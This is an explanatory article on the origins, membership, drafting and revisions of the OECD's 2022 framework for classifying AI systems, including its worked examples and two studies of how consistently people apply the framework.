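# The OECD expert group on classifying AI systems and the drafting of its 2022 framework

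## How the group was formed, who sat on it and who wrote the text

The OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems is a set of questions for describing an artificial intelligence (AI) system in terms that matter to public policy: who uses it, in what industry, on what data, with what kind of model, and with how much human involvement. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published it on 22 February 2022. The term "AI" covers virtual assistants, self-driving vehicles and algorithms that recommend videos to children, which raise very different problems. The framework gives officials a common way to tell these systems apart before deciding how to treat them. OECD staff and more than sixty experts worked on it for about two years.

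### The OECD and its AI Principles

The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. It had 36 members in May 2019 and 37 in 2020. It gathers statistics, compares national policies and adopts recommendations, which carry political weight but are not legally binding. Delegates from the member governments sit on its committees, and a permanent staff, the Secretariat, organises the work and prepares the papers. The Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP), which the OECD renamed the Digital Policy Committee in 2024, is responsible for AI.

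In May 2018 CDEP agreed to form a group of experts to work out what a set of international principles on AI should cover. The group had more than 50 members and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, twice in Paris, once at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and once in Dubai. CDEP then turned the group's output into a draft, which ministers adopted on 22 May 2019, according to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). All 36 OECD members signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, as AIhub reported in *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

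The Recommendation contains the ten OECD AI Principles. Five are values for anyone who builds or runs AI: inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. The other five advise governments on research funding, digital infrastructure, regulation, skills and international co-operation. All ten are short and general. An official cannot tell from them which principles a given system puts at risk, and the classification framework was later meant to help with this.

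The 2018-19 expert group also produced a definition of an AI system. The Recommendation defines it as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans, and thereby influences a real or virtual environment. In a longer version, the system perceives an environment through data or human input, abstracts what it perceives into a model, and uses the model to work out options for outcomes. According to an early OECD blog post, this definition inspired the framework's structure. The environment became the heading "Context", the input became "Data and Input", and the last two steps became "AI Model" and "Task and Output". The framework calls these main headings dimensions and the individual questions under them criteria.

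The framework changed two words of the definition it inherited. It replaced "interpret" with "use" to avoid confusion with the interpretability of a model, and it dropped "decisions" because the experts held that only humans really decide. The second change is open to dispute, since a bank can let software turn down a loan without human review. It also did not last. The OECD kept "decisions" when it revised the official definition in November 2023, mainly to take in generative AI.

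### The network of experts

In July 2019, two months after ministers adopted the Principles, CDEP decided to create the OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI) as a standing successor to the expert group. ONE AI was an informal body that would advise on putting the Principles into practice but had no decision-making power. It first met in Paris on 26 and 27 February 2020. On the second day, the OECD also launched its AI Policy Observatory, a website that collects national AI policies and data. The OECD (2020) counted representatives of 30 countries, the European Commission and several international organisations at the meeting.

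The network's first chair was Adam Murray, a US State Department official and CDEP delegate. In a post for the OECD (2020), he wrote that it had over 70 members and three working groups: one to classify AI systems, one to collect good practice on the five values-based principles, and one to collect it on national policies. By the 2021 public consultation, the OECD was reporting more than 200 experts and had added a task force on AI compute, the computing power that AI requires.

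Member governments and the European Commission nominate people to ONE AI. Four bodies that represent outside interests at the committee also nominate people: Business at OECD (BIAC) for companies, the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) for organised labour, CSISAC for civil society, and ITAC for the internet's technical community. The Secretariat then invites further experts to fill gaps in knowledge or improve the balance of gender, region and interest.

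Under terms of reference that the OECD drew up some years later, each country may nominate two full members per group, with extra observers in some cases. The Secretariat proposes the co-chairs, the co-chairs decide whether to invite a nominee, and nobody is paid. Because these rules came later, they are not evidence of how the classification group worked in 2020. If the limit of two existed then, it was not applied strictly, since the United States had six people on the group's list by 2021.

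### From measuring AI to describing it for policymakers

The classification group began as a measurement project. At the session on 27 February 2020, the stated aim for late that year was to "reach a broad agreement on an approach to quantify AI consistently across domains". Most of the speakers worked on measurement. Kuansan Wang of Microsoft explained how a clustering algorithm could sort research papers into types of AI. Giuditta de Prato of the Commission's Joint Research Centre presented a definition of AI for use in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications. Fernando Galindo-Rueda, an OECD economist, described how the organisation had defined other technologies for statistical purposes, and two analysts reported on national surveys of AI use in firms. At the Observatory's launch the same day, Michael Schoenstein, who headed strategic foresight in the German labour ministry's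 policy lab, argued that without a shared meaning of "AI", nobody knows what they are measuring or whether a policy has worked.

One of the two break-out sessions in Paris dealt with a second strand, what AI applications do. Kathleen Walch of the research firm Cognilytica presented its "seven patterns of AI" there. This strand influenced the finished framework more clearly than the first. The framework's list of system tasks, such as recognition, forecasting and personalisation, draws on Cognilytica's patterns, although the group added some tasks and removed others.

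The group then held twelve online meetings, which the OECD (2021) listed at the back of the consultation draft, the preliminary version open to public comment until 30 June 2021. The first two, on 28 May and 15 June 2020, settled the scope. The group's purpose seems to have changed in those weeks. On 17 June the sister group on trustworthy AI agreed a concept note in which the OECD expected the classification group to "flag policy considerations" attached to a system's context, data, model and output. All four later became dimensions of the framework. The note did not assign the group any counting. Murray's post of the same year described the mission as a "simplified, user-friendly classification framework", with indicators for measuring the adoption of trustworthy AI as a parallel stream of work.

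The meetings then moved quickly:

- In July 2020 the members went over the results of a survey and studied model cards, the short documents in which developers describe a model's properties. They also discussed outlines for the model and context dimensions.
- In September they outlined the other two dimensions and tried the whole on an existing AI system.
- On 22 October they discussed an interim report to CDEP, and on 2 December the committee's first reactions.
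- Between 16 December and 15 February 2021 they tested the draft informally on real systems, went through comments from delegates, parliamentarians and their own professional circles, and revised the model dimension.
- On 2 March 2021 they looked at preliminary work on the effects of AI in different sectors.

By the end of 2020 the OECD was presenting the draft to the public as a simple lens through which policymakers could view any AI system. The list of meetings does not explain why the aim changed. A likely reason is that CDEP had asked ONE AI to produce guidance for implementing the Principles. A statistical definition of AI would have served economists well but contributed little to that guidance. The original purpose remained, though. The OECD's slides for the launch event, *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), still list a common understanding of AI "and metrics" as the first goal.

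The group's name also changed. It started as the Working Group on the Classification of AI Systems (WG CAI). The acknowledgements of the final text use the name Working Group on AI Classification & Risk, but the membership annex keeps the old one. In slides from March 2022, the OECD (2022) called it the Expert Group on AI Classification & Risk. The added word "Risk" reflects a third purpose, risk assessment, which the group had begun to outline in the consultation draft and worked on in earnest after publication.

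### Who sat on the group

The OECD published two membership lists, one in the consultation draft and one in the final framework, Digital Economy Paper No. 323 (OECD, 2022). Both lists give a country or category for each member, and the counts compare as follows.

| Delegation or category | Consultation draft (2021) | 2022 framework |
|---|---|---|
| National delegations | 27, from 15 countries | 31, from 14 countries |
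| European Commission | 3 | 6 |
| Other intergovernmental organisations | 2 | 2 |
| Business | 11 | 13 |
| Technical community | 9 | 8 |
| Civil society and academia | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 64 | 75 |

These totals fit the OECD's usual phrase, "over 60 experts". They are harder to reconcile with its blog post of late 2020, in which it reported more than 57 people "in over 40 countries".

Fourteen people joined between the two lists and three left. Four others stayed but changed category, so small differences in the table mean little. Olivia Erdelyi, a legal scholar, moved from New Zealand's delegation to business, which left New Zealand with no delegates. Clara Neppel moved from the technical community to business while working for the same engineering association, the IEEE. Not all national delegates were civil servants, and Ireland's two were both university researchers. Brazil, Egypt, Russia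 and the United Arab Emirates, which are not OECD members, had delegates on both lists. The United States had the largest delegation, which grew from six to eight and included members from the White House, the standards institute NIST and the Government Accountability Office. Japan's grew from two to five.

The most telling additions were four people from the European Commission: Kilian Gross, Juha Heikkilä, Tatjana Evas and Irina Orssich. All worked at DG Connect, the department in charge of digital policy, where Gross headed the unit for AI policy. They joined after the consultation draft, while the Commission was steering its proposal for an AI Act, which also sorts AI systems, but by level of risk and with legal consequences. Until then the Commission's members had been two researchers from its Joint Research Centre and one policy adviser, Eric Badique, who appears on the second list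 as an independent expert. The acknowledgements of the 2022 framework thank all four for their contributions but do not describe those contributions. Their presence is good evidence that the people behind the AI Act followed the work closely, but it does not by itself show that they shaped the wording.

Neither list has a member representing organised labour, although TUAC, the trade union body, had the right to nominate people to ONE AI and two trade unionists had been full members of the 2018-19 expert group. One of them, Christina Colclough of UNI Global Union, spoke at ONE AI's first meeting. The other three stakeholder bodies all had someone in the classification group: Nicole Primmer of BIAC, Suso Baleato of CSISAC, and Neppel, who also represented the technical committee at the OECD. The gap is odd because the money came from a labour ministry. The framework was part of AI-WIPS, an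 OECD programme on AI in work, innovation, productivity and skills, which the German Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs supported. The ministry and its policy lab had three people on the first list and two on the second, so the group did hear from people who worked on labour and employment, but they were officials of the funder. Unions could still comment in the public consultation, and the OECD thanks Nicolas Blanc of the French managers' union CFE-CGC among those who did.

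Eleven people on the 2021 list had also been members of the 2018-19 expert group, judging by the OECD's list of its participants. Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, had co-moderated the subgroup on the question "What is AI?" and presented the subgroup's definition to the Paris meeting. Jim Kurose and Nozha Boujemaa had led the subgroup on the AI system lifecycle, the sequence of stages from design to operation. The framework uses this lifecycle to match each dimension with the people responsible for it.

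Grobelnik became one of three co-chairs. The second was Dewey Murdick, director of data science at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. The third was Jack Clark, whose affiliation differs between documents. In 2020 he was listed as policy director of OpenAI, the company that made GPT-3. The consultation draft lists him as co-chair of the AI Index, a yearly statistical report from Stanford University. The 2022 framework lists him under Anthropic in the acknowledgements, but still as co-chair of the AI Index in the membership list, which is in an annex. Clark left OpenAI during the group's work and helped to found Anthropic, another AI developer; the AI Index was a separate role. The acknowledgements evidently give his employer at the time of publication, while the annex keeps the older entry. Both lists place him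 in the technical community, so a reader who relied on them would miss that one of the three co-chairs came from the companies whose products the framework describes.

The second list marks Clark as co-chair "in 2020-21" and adds a new co-chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, head of digitalisation and AI at VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and information technology. He had been an ordinary member in 2021. The acknowledgements do not list him as a co-chair, so he probably took over from Clark when the text was nearly finished.

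### Who wrote it and who approved it

The framework has eleven named writers, four of them OECD staff. Karine Perset, who ran the OECD's AI unit, "led the report development and drafting", according to the acknowledgements. Three of her colleagues, Luis Aranda, Louise Hatem and Nobuhisa Nishigata, researched and drafted key sections. So did the three original co-chairs and four other people from outside the OECD staff: Hallensleben, Catherine Aiken of CSET, Tim Rudner of the University of Oxford, and Peter Cihon of the software platform GitHub. Only six of the group's 75 listed members are among the eleven, and none of the six sat for a government. Cihon is on neither membership list.

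Between the full meetings, a smaller steering group of the co-chairs, the Secretariat and some consultants whom the OECD does not name met regularly. They presumably set the agenda and prepared the successive drafts, and the wider membership responded. This is the usual division of labour at the OECD, whose later terms of reference assign the Secretariat to draft each group's reports to reflect its deliberations. The launch slides describe the framework as the "consensus of group of 60+ experts", which can mean that the members accepted the text but not that they all wrote it.

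Two of the eleven writers worked at CSET. While the OECD's discussions were still going on, the centre ran an experiment on how well people can use frameworks for classifying AI systems, which it reported in *Testing Frameworks for the Classification of AI Systems*. Some of the best evidence on the OECD framework therefore comes from an institution that helped write it.

CDEP approved the text on 13 January 2022 by written procedure, meaning by correspondence, without a debate in session. The committee had commented on the interim report in late 2020, and the final version carries a committee reference number from that year. Its chair, Yoichi Iida of Japan's communications ministry, was also a member of the classification group. CDEP's approval means that the member governments accepted the framework's publication by the OECD. It did not make the framework a recommendation like the Principles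 or oblige any government to use it.

The acknowledgements give the wrong end date for the group's meetings. The stated period, "between February 2020 and December 2022", would put the last meeting ten months after publication. The same page places the work in 2020 and 2021, so the intended date was almost certainly December 2021, a few weeks before CDEP approved the framework.

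## What changed between the 2021 draft and the 2022 text

The framework approved in January 2022 has five dimensions and 37 criteria, up from four dimensions and 31 criteria in the spring 2021 draft. The group also dropped the method for assessing risk that took up the last part of the draft. The main event between the two versions was a public consultation.

### The consultation

The OECD's *Report for public consultation* (2021) went online on 20 May 2021, and the OECD took comments from 31 May to 30 June. People could respond in two ways. They could fill in an online survey, using the draft to classify a real AI system in 5 to 15 minutes, or they could email comments on the whole report or on one dimension. The OECD asked them five questions:

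1. Should there be a core set of criteria, separate from more complex or technical ones?
2. Which criteria should be core and which optional?
3. Can people classify AI systems consistently and reliably with the core criteria?
4. Which criteria belong in a more detailed, technical framework?
5. Should particular industries or uses have criteria of their own?

The OECD worded the first question in two ways. In the draft, the core was to cover information that is "generally accessible", while the OECD's website described a core framework for "less-technical audiences". These criteria differ because a less technical reader can understand the question of whether a dataset represents the population, but few people outside the developer have the information to answer it.

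Respondents answered whichever version of the question they had seen. Tolan, Hupont and colleagues (2022), in *Comments to OECD framework for the classification of AI systems*, answered the version about audiences. They were scientists at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre writing in a personal capacity, and one of them, Emilia Gómez, belonged to the classification group. They found the draft easy enough for non-specialists and warned that two versions of the framework might mislead people. Bioni, Aguiar and colleagues (2021), in *Data Privacy Brasil Research Association Response to the Public Consultation*, answered the version about accessible information and gave the distinction conditional support. The OECD kept a single framework, dropped the label "optional" and marked the criteria for which objective and consistent information is hard to find.

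Members of the wider expert network helped publicise the consultation. Ndemo (2021) passed the call on to KICTANet, a Kenyan mailing list, in *Public consultation on OECD Framework for Classifying AI Systems*, and someone from KICTANet later completed the survey. For written feedback, the OECD thanked officials from Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Portugal and Singapore, and the United Kingdom's statistics office. It also thanked people from companies such as Deloitte, Lenovo, Philips and Sberbank, several trade associations, and campaign groups including the Future of Life Institute, the Centre for AI and Digital Policy and the European Centre for Not-for-Profit Law.

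The OECD credits the consultation with "significant revisions and improvements" but does not say which comments led to which changes, so any link is an inference from comparing the texts. Some links are easy to guess. The Association of Test Publishers was among those thanked, and the annex of sample AI uses gained psychometric assessment, exam scoring and the detection of exam fraud. The group also added a warning that systems with badly specified goals may drift from their intended behaviour, which is a long-standing concern of the Future of Life Institute, though others in the field share it.

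### From four dimensions to five

The final dimensions, as the OECD defines them, are:

- **People and Planet** covers the people who use a system or feel its effects, and what those effects are. One criterion is the users' competence, from amateur to AI expert. Another is whether people can opt out of the system or challenge its output.
- **Economic Context** covers the setting in which an organisation uses the system, such as the industrial sector and whether a breakdown would disrupt essential services.
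- **Data and Input** covers the data or expert knowledge that goes into the system. Its criteria include where the data come from and whether they identify individuals.
- **AI Model** covers the model's type and how developers build and use it. A model may be symbolic (resting on rules that people write), statistical (finding patterns in data) or a hybrid of the two.
- **Task and Output** covers what the system does, for example recognition or forecasting, and how far it can act without a person.

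The group split the draft's Context dimension into two dimensions in the 2022 framework, People & Planet and Economic Context, and divided its eleven criteria between them. It kept every criterion from the draft and added six.

| Final dimension | Criteria taken from the draft | Moved in or added |
|---|---|---|
| People and Planet | 5, all from Context | Job displacement, from Task and Output |
| Economic Context | 6, all from Context | None |
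| Data and Input | 9 | None |
| AI Model | 6 | Availability of information; licensing rights; one or several models; development and maintenance; transparency and explainability |
| Task and Output | 4 | Evaluation methods |

The OECD does not explain the split. The new dimension shares its name with the first of the ten AI Principles, and the OECD places it at the centre of the framework. In the draft, effects on well-being were optional and came last in a long list that began with industrial sectors. They are now part of a standard criterion that also covers society and the environment. The two dimensions still overlap slightly, because the definition of Economic Context includes the "natural and physical environment".

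The group moved job displacement from the properties of the task in the draft to the effects on people in the 2022 text. The draft had two levels of displacement, high and low. The group added a third, "no displacement potential", for work that people could not do with the same accuracy or at the same scale, such as some kinds of cyberattack detection.

The change to optionality, the degree of choice people have about a system, matters more for individuals. The draft allowed three answers: users cannot opt out, can opt out, or can override or correct the output. The final criterion, "optionality and redress", includes answers for challenging an output and reversing it afterwards. The OECD also extended the definition from users to everyone affected, but the answers still refer only to users. Many systems affect people who don't use them, as the credit-scoring example shows.

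Effects on critical functions also went from optional to standard. A function is critical if its interruption would seriously harm health, safety, essential services or prosperity. A system can affect a critical function because of its sector, such as energy, or because of what it does, such as running elections. The OECD excludes some systems in critical sectors, such as software that records working hours in a hospital. The business model and the choice between central and distributed training became standard too. Displacement and the structure of the data went from standard to optional and now carry the mark for scarce information.

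One revision weakened the framework by removing the row for privacy, family life and the protection of personal data from the draft's checklist of human rights. Privacy still appears as an example in the summary table and in the questions about personal data, but people using the checklist will not be prompted to consider it. The rows for the rights of children, older people and people with disabilities were also removed, although "children or other vulnerable or marginalised groups" remain among the possible stakeholders.

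### New questions about the model

Five of the six new criteria concern the AI model. Two of them, availability of information and transparency, cover how much information about the model is available and whether people can understand its outputs. Both go in the direction favoured by EPIC (2022), an American privacy group that expressed a particular interest in algorithmic transparency in its submission. EPIC also promotes principles called the Universal Guidelines for AI, which the OECD did not take up by name.

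The OECD filled in the form for four systems: a credit-scoring tool, the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, software that manages a factory, and the language model GPT-3. In practice, the criteria on transparency and the availability of information do little to separate one system from another. All four systems are marked "context-dependent" on transparency and "yes" on the availability of information, although the second criterion offers a choice between detailed information, some and none.

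Industry comments had a clearer effect on the text. BSA (2021), the software industry's trade association, sent its comments on the last day of the consultation. The new criterion on development and maintenance cites BSA's framework on bias and distinguishes three kinds of model: universal models, which a developer supplies in the same form to many customers; customisable models, which customers can adapt or retrain; and tailored models, which a developer trains for a customer on that customer's data. The OECD adds that the developer should do most of the risk management for universal and tailored models, and that much of it would "likely shift" to the customer for customisable ones. This suits software companies whose customers retrain their products. The division is also reasonable, because the original developer may never see the new data, but it could leave a small customer responsible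 for faults that were in the model from the start.

### The abandoned risk assessment

In the third part of the draft, the OECD argued that the answers used to classify a system could also yield a basic risk assessment "without requiring additional input". This assessment was meant only to separate systems at the lowest level of risk from all the others, which would need closer analysis and perhaps regulation.

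The method had two parts. Some answers were "showstoppers", any one of which ruled out the lowest level. There were ten. One was that the system itself performs a critical function. The others were direct and immediate risks to:

- life and physical or mental integrity
- liberty and security
- a fair trial
- freedom of thought
- freedom of expression
- education
- democracy and free elections
- health
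- housing

Most of the remaining answers changed a cumulative score. Effects on workers, for example, raised it, and anonymous data lowered it. Policymakers would then decide how to weight the answers and what maximum score still counted as low risk.

The choice of showstoppers is debatable. Discrimination and violations of privacy were not among them and counted only towards the score, so favourable answers elsewhere could in principle have offset them. But the method might also have left few systems at the lowest level. The draft's answers for GPT-3 list possible effects on fair trials, freedom of thought and elections. If those count as direct risks, even a tool for creative writing would have failed on all three.

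The OECD had called the method illustrative and made further work conditional on "positive feedback". It does not say whether the feedback was negative. The draft was also out of date, because it still cited a Commission white paper with two levels of risk. In April 2021, before the consultation opened, the Commission had proposed an AI Act with four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The final text describes those four levels and leaves the OECD's own method to later work. The OECD also withdrew the central claim, and now says that a classification could help to assess risk when "augmented by information on governance and risk mitigation processes".

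In a smaller change, the 2022 text dropped a chart in which members of the expert network had rated how relevant each of the ten Principles was to thirteen industrial sectors. They had rated nine of the ten "very relevant" to health and social work, which would not have helped a health ministry set priorities.

### "Decisions" and the limits of the framework

Both versions leave "decisions" out of the 2019 definition of an AI system, on the view that only humans really decide. The group replaced the word with "other outcomes", which covers almost anything, so the change did not narrow the definition. The group seems to have wanted to keep responsibility with people.

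That view fits poorly with the framework's own scale of autonomy, where a system at the highest level acts on its output "without human involvement". The group also broke its own rule in a sample question about whether it is possible to identify the data that a system "uses to make decisions".

The final text is more explicit than the draft about what it does not cover: how a company or institution governs its AI, what it does to mitigate harm, and how anyone enforces the rules. Two banks with the same credit-scoring software could receive nearly the same classification even if only one of them audits the results. In *Comments on OECD Framework to Classify AI Systems* (2022), a respondent had asked the OECD to consider work on trustworthiness, data and mitigation by SC 42, the international standards committee for AI. The OECD mentions that standards bodies are working on risk, but it leaves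 mitigation out of the framework.

The 2022 text also excludes military uses, in a parenthesis before the list of industrial sectors. The annex of sample applications nevertheless includes drone surveillance and military command and control.

### A credit score in five dimensions

The OECD uses credit scoring to show how the form works. A bank's software takes an applicant's details and payment history, applies rules and a statistical model, and produces a score that helps the bank decide whether to grant a loan.

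Under People and Planet, the user is a bank employee, classed as an amateur, and those affected are consumers and the bank. Elsewhere the OECD names the financial regulator instead of the bank. The optionality answer, "cannot opt out", makes sense only for the applicant, who is not the user. Possible effects on rights include discrimination, loss of property and "absence of arbitrary sentencing". The last is odd for a loan application and apparently comes from relabelling the draft's row on fair trials and legal remedies. Unlike the draft, the final version does not flag privacy for this system.

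The final text's answer on well-being is almost certainly a mistake. Someone seems to have copied the wrong column. In the draft, a credit score might affect only two areas: housing, and income and wealth. The final text omits both and lists seven others, including the environment, civic engagement and work-life balance. These are all the areas that the draft had marked "no impact", except subjective well-being, which the group had removed from the checklist.

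The other dimensions give a more useful picture:

- **Economic Context:** The system belongs to finance and insurance, serves sales and customer service, and performs a critical function. Deployment is broad and the technology is fully mature.
- **Data and Input:** The data come from experts, from the applicant, from observed payments and from earlier scores. They are personal and identify the applicant. Some are fixed, such as gender, while payments arrive in real time. Their quality is unknown.
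- **AI Model:** The model is a proprietary hybrid of rules and statistics that adapts to new data as it runs. To the question of whether there is one model or several, the OECD's answer is "yes".
- **Task and Output:** The system forecasts and reasons from stored knowledge. Its autonomy is low, meaning that it acts only if a person agrees.

Together, these answers point to the policy problem, which is that the software uses identified personal data of unknown quality, possibly including gender, to help make a decision that applicants cannot avoid. An official could then turn to the Principles on fairness, transparency and accountability, but the form does not link the answers to those Principles or weight any answer more than another.

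The answer for the core application area looks like another error. The draft had left it "to be determined", and the final answer is human language technologies. The OECD defines these as systems that work with text and speech. The group had just added a more suitable category, automation and optimisation, which covers prediction from structured data.

### GPT-3 as the hard case

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, continues or rewrites the text it is given. The OECD calls it a general-purpose system that could serve any sector of the economy. This is a problem for a form that begins with users, sector and effects, because the same model can run a tool for writing stories and a tool that gives medical advice, and the two may need very different treatment.

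The group solved this by picking one application. The draft mentions several and then refers only to "the earlier example", so it is unclear which one it means. The final text specifies creative writing. On that basis, the user is an amateur who can opt out, the sector is information and communication, deployment is narrow, and a breakdown would not affect essential services. The system might affect jobs, education, equality and the quality of democratic institutions.

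The 2022 form names a single application, creative writing, at the top, but its answers are nearly the same as in the draft and still describe GPT-3 in general. Several do not fit creative writing. The business function is "any", the examples of use include business intelligence and journalism, and the tasks include recognition and personalisation.

Some technical answers are doubtful too. The OECD classes GPT-3 as deterministic, meaning that it gives a single outcome, but the model normally produces different text each time from the same prompt. The OECD also lists the scale of GPT-3's data as "very large", which the framework defines as at least one exabyte, or a billion gigabytes. OpenAI reported tens of terabytes of raw text, tens of thousands of times less. OpenAI's former policy director had co-chaired the group, which makes these slips surprising.

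The final text addresses generality directly, which the draft did not. The OECD defines it as the ability to perform several tasks, including some the system was not initially trained for, and says that no single criterion measures it. Three criteria together may indicate it: the scale of the data, how the developer supplies and maintains the model, and whether the system combines several tasks. The OECD marks all three as information that is hard to find. For GPT-3, its answer to the second criterion is "context-dependent".

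## Two tests of whether people classify the same system alike

A common vocabulary helps only if people use it the same way. A shared inventory of AI systems is of little use if one ministry records a system as highly autonomous and another records it as a mere aid to staff. Two tests give some idea of how often people agree. CSET ran an experiment with members of the American public in late 2020, and the OECD put a survey online during the consultation of June 2021. Both measured consistency, or how often people give the same answer about the same system. CSET also measured accuracy, or how often their answers match those of experts.

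### The CSET experiment

*Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) reports that 361 people in the United States took part. CSET recruited them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each person read one of four frameworks and used it to classify three to five real systems from a short description of each. They produced 1,831 classifications. That total is slightly too high, because it includes 921 from the second round, in which 179 people classified at most five systems each and so could have completed no more than 895. The extra classifications may come from people who did not finish.

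The four frameworks were:

- **Framework A** had two criteria, autonomy (high, medium, low or none) and impact (high, medium or low). Some respondents could also consult a rubric, a table summarising the levels.
- **Framework B** had shorter definitions and three levels of autonomy: significant, some and minimal.
- **Framework C** had the same definitions as B but called the levels action, decision and perception.
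- **Framework D** was an early version of the OECD framework, with nine criteria under the four dimensions of the time.

The first three came from CSET's discussions with the US Department of Homeland Security. CSET called an answer consistent if at least 65 percent of respondents chose it, which left enough margin for error to be fairly sure that a real majority agreed.

CSET was not a neutral examiner, since Aiken and her colleague Dewey Murdick helped write the framework. On the project's website, Aiken and Dunn's *Classifying AI Systems* acknowledges guidance from three of the OECD officials who wrote the text. But the results did not favour the OECD's version, so it is hard to believe that CSET tilted them towards it.

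### How the early OECD version did

Respondents used Framework D to classify seven systems, including a missile defence system, a credit-scoring tool and software that predicts harmful interactions between drugs. Nine criteria for seven systems make 63 items. Respondents agreed on 32 of them (51 percent), and 30 of those answers matched the experts' (48 percent of all items). Aiken gives the following counts for each criterion.

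| Criterion | Possible answers | Systems with a consistent answer, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial sector | 21 | 4 |
| Effects on individuals | 3 | 5 |
| Critical activity | 2 | 5 |
| Type of user | 3 | 5 |
| Data collection | 3 | 3 |
| Data structure | 4 | 2 |
| How the model acquires its capabilities | 3 | 1 |
| Task | 7 (several allowed) | 6 |
| Autonomy | 3 | 1 |

The result for tasks looks better than it is, because people could select as many tasks as they liked and only one had to be correct. Choosing the right sector was harder because there were 21 options, so that result is stronger than it appears.

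Respondents never rated a system's autonomy both consistently and accurately. They agreed only on Caster, the drug-interaction software, which 76 percent rated as medium and the experts rated as low. The public had a good case for medium. The questionnaire, CSET's *Classifying AI Systems*, defines a medium-autonomy system as one that "provides predictions or recommendations for human action" and a low-autonomy system as one that identifies information for a human decision. Caster predicts interactions, which scientists then evaluate. Aiken treats accuracy as the weaker measure because the experts, usually three to five per system, disagreed among themselves and had to settle on one answer without full knowledge of the system.

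All four frameworks had questions on autonomy and impact. On these two criteria, Framework D reached 43 percent consistency and the much simpler Framework C reached 44 percent. The comparison is rough, because D's question on impact was worded differently and the sets of systems differed slightly. On the five systems that people classified with every framework, C had the highest consistency, at 60 percent. The results give no sign that the longer form helped people think more carefully about the two questions that policymakers had stressed most.

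The test was also easier than the full framework would have been, because it left out the scale, quality and provenance of data, the type of model and several other criteria. CSET explained in a memo of 11 January 2021 on the OECD's website (OECD, 2021) that some of these criteria had no defined answers, while others needed too much jargon or more information than a short description could hold. Many people still gave up. At that stage, 48 percent of all unfinished responses came from people who had abandoned Framework D, and 10 percent from people who had stopped after reading the other frameworks. Framework D's users had to classify only three systems, while users of the other frameworks had to classify five. The published results therefore describe the more persistent respondents, and Aiken's brief gives no drop-out figures.

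The memo also shows that early results can be unstable. After 38 people had used Framework D, CSET listed autonomy among the criteria people handled well, with a majority giving the accurate answer for all but two systems. In the full results, a majority gave the same answer, accurate or not, for only three of the seven systems.

CSET's researchers had added the category "amateur" for users without training, and the OECD adopted it in the framework. They also suggested asking whether a decision can be reversed, and this question became part of the final criterion on optionality and redress.

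Aiken found no significant link between accuracy and how familiar people said they were with AI, though only 13 percent claimed high familiarity. Officials are the framework's main audience, but CSET could recruit only 11. The officials averaged 58 percent accuracy, compared with 52 percent for the public, but none of them used Framework D.

### The consultation survey

The OECD's survey reached a different group, including statisticians, company staff, academics and civil servants from many countries, with a large contingent from Brazil. A few respondents had inside knowledge of the framework. One was Nobuhisa Nishigata, who had drafted parts of it at the OECD and is listed under Japan's communications ministry.

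The OECD reports the number of responses differently in different places. In the results table of the 2022 framework, it counts over 850 forms, of which 151 were complete and 700 partial, so fewer than one in five was usable. An annex to the same text gives "over 800", evidently the same number rounded down. The OECD's launch slides give more than 850 "comments & survey responses", which combines the forms with written comments. There were only a few dozen comments, so this figure is consistent with the one in the table. The 151 complete forms all concern seven systems chosen by the OECD. Another 18 people classified a system of their own, which brings the total to 169, consistent with Aiken's figure of "more than 160".

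Five of the seven systems in the OECD's survey came from CSET's experiment. The OECD replaced missile defence and a search-and-rescue system with a voice assistant and a shopping recommendation engine. The survey was longer than CSET's, but the OECD published results for only 23 of the final framework's 37 criteria, including just three of the eleven about the AI model.

For each criterion, the OECD gives the average share of people who chose the same answer. The highest was 85 percent, on whether personal data identify individuals. The lowest was 52 percent, on the quality and appropriateness of the data. Autonomy was again near the bottom, at 56 percent.

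### Social questions, technical questions and chance

The OECD concluded that people were "significantly better" at the social and economic criteria than at the technical ones. Averaging its figures by dimension gives a modest gap:

- People and Planet: 70 percent
- Economic Context: 71 percent
- Data and Input: 66 percent
- AI Model: 65 percent
- Task and Output: 64 percent

Even these averages are misleading, because some questions had two possible answers and others had three. The most popular answer must get at least half the votes when there are two options, but only a third when there are three. It averaged 70 percent both on whether a system affects critical activities, which had two options, and on risks to human rights, which had three, so the human rights result shows more agreement.

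A rough correction is to rescale each figure so that an even split counts as 0 and unanimity as 100. With two possible answers, this means subtracting 50 and dividing by 50, which turns 70 percent into 40 percent. With three, it means subtracting 33.3 and dividing by 66.7, which turns 70 percent into 55 percent. In the table below, the social criteria are those in the first two dimensions. The table leaves out tasks, which had seven options.

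| Criteria | Average agreement | Rescaled, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Social, two answers | 74.5% | 49 |
| Technical, two answers | 75.6% | 51 |
| Social, three answers | 66.6% | 50 |
| Technical, three answers | 58.1% | 37 |

So the OECD's conclusion is right for technical questions with three answers, such as those on data quality, model building and autonomy. On technical questions with two answers, people did as well as on the social ones. Researchers usually account for chance agreement with a statistic such as Fleiss' kappa, which is zero when people agree no more often than chance. Neither CSET nor the OECD published one. CSET did calculate how often pairs of respondents agreed under Frameworks A, B and C. The lowest figure was 28 percent, for autonomy under Framework A. That question had four options, so random answers would agree 25 percent of the time.

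The OECD also reported that technical questions produced many uncertain or blank answers. Across the 17 questions for which it published the share of such answers, the average was 15 percent for technical questions and slightly under 15 percent for social ones. Among the technical questions, only those about the AI model stood out, at 24 percent. The share was similar for the questions about whether anyone could opt out of a system (25 percent) and what its business model was (22 percent).

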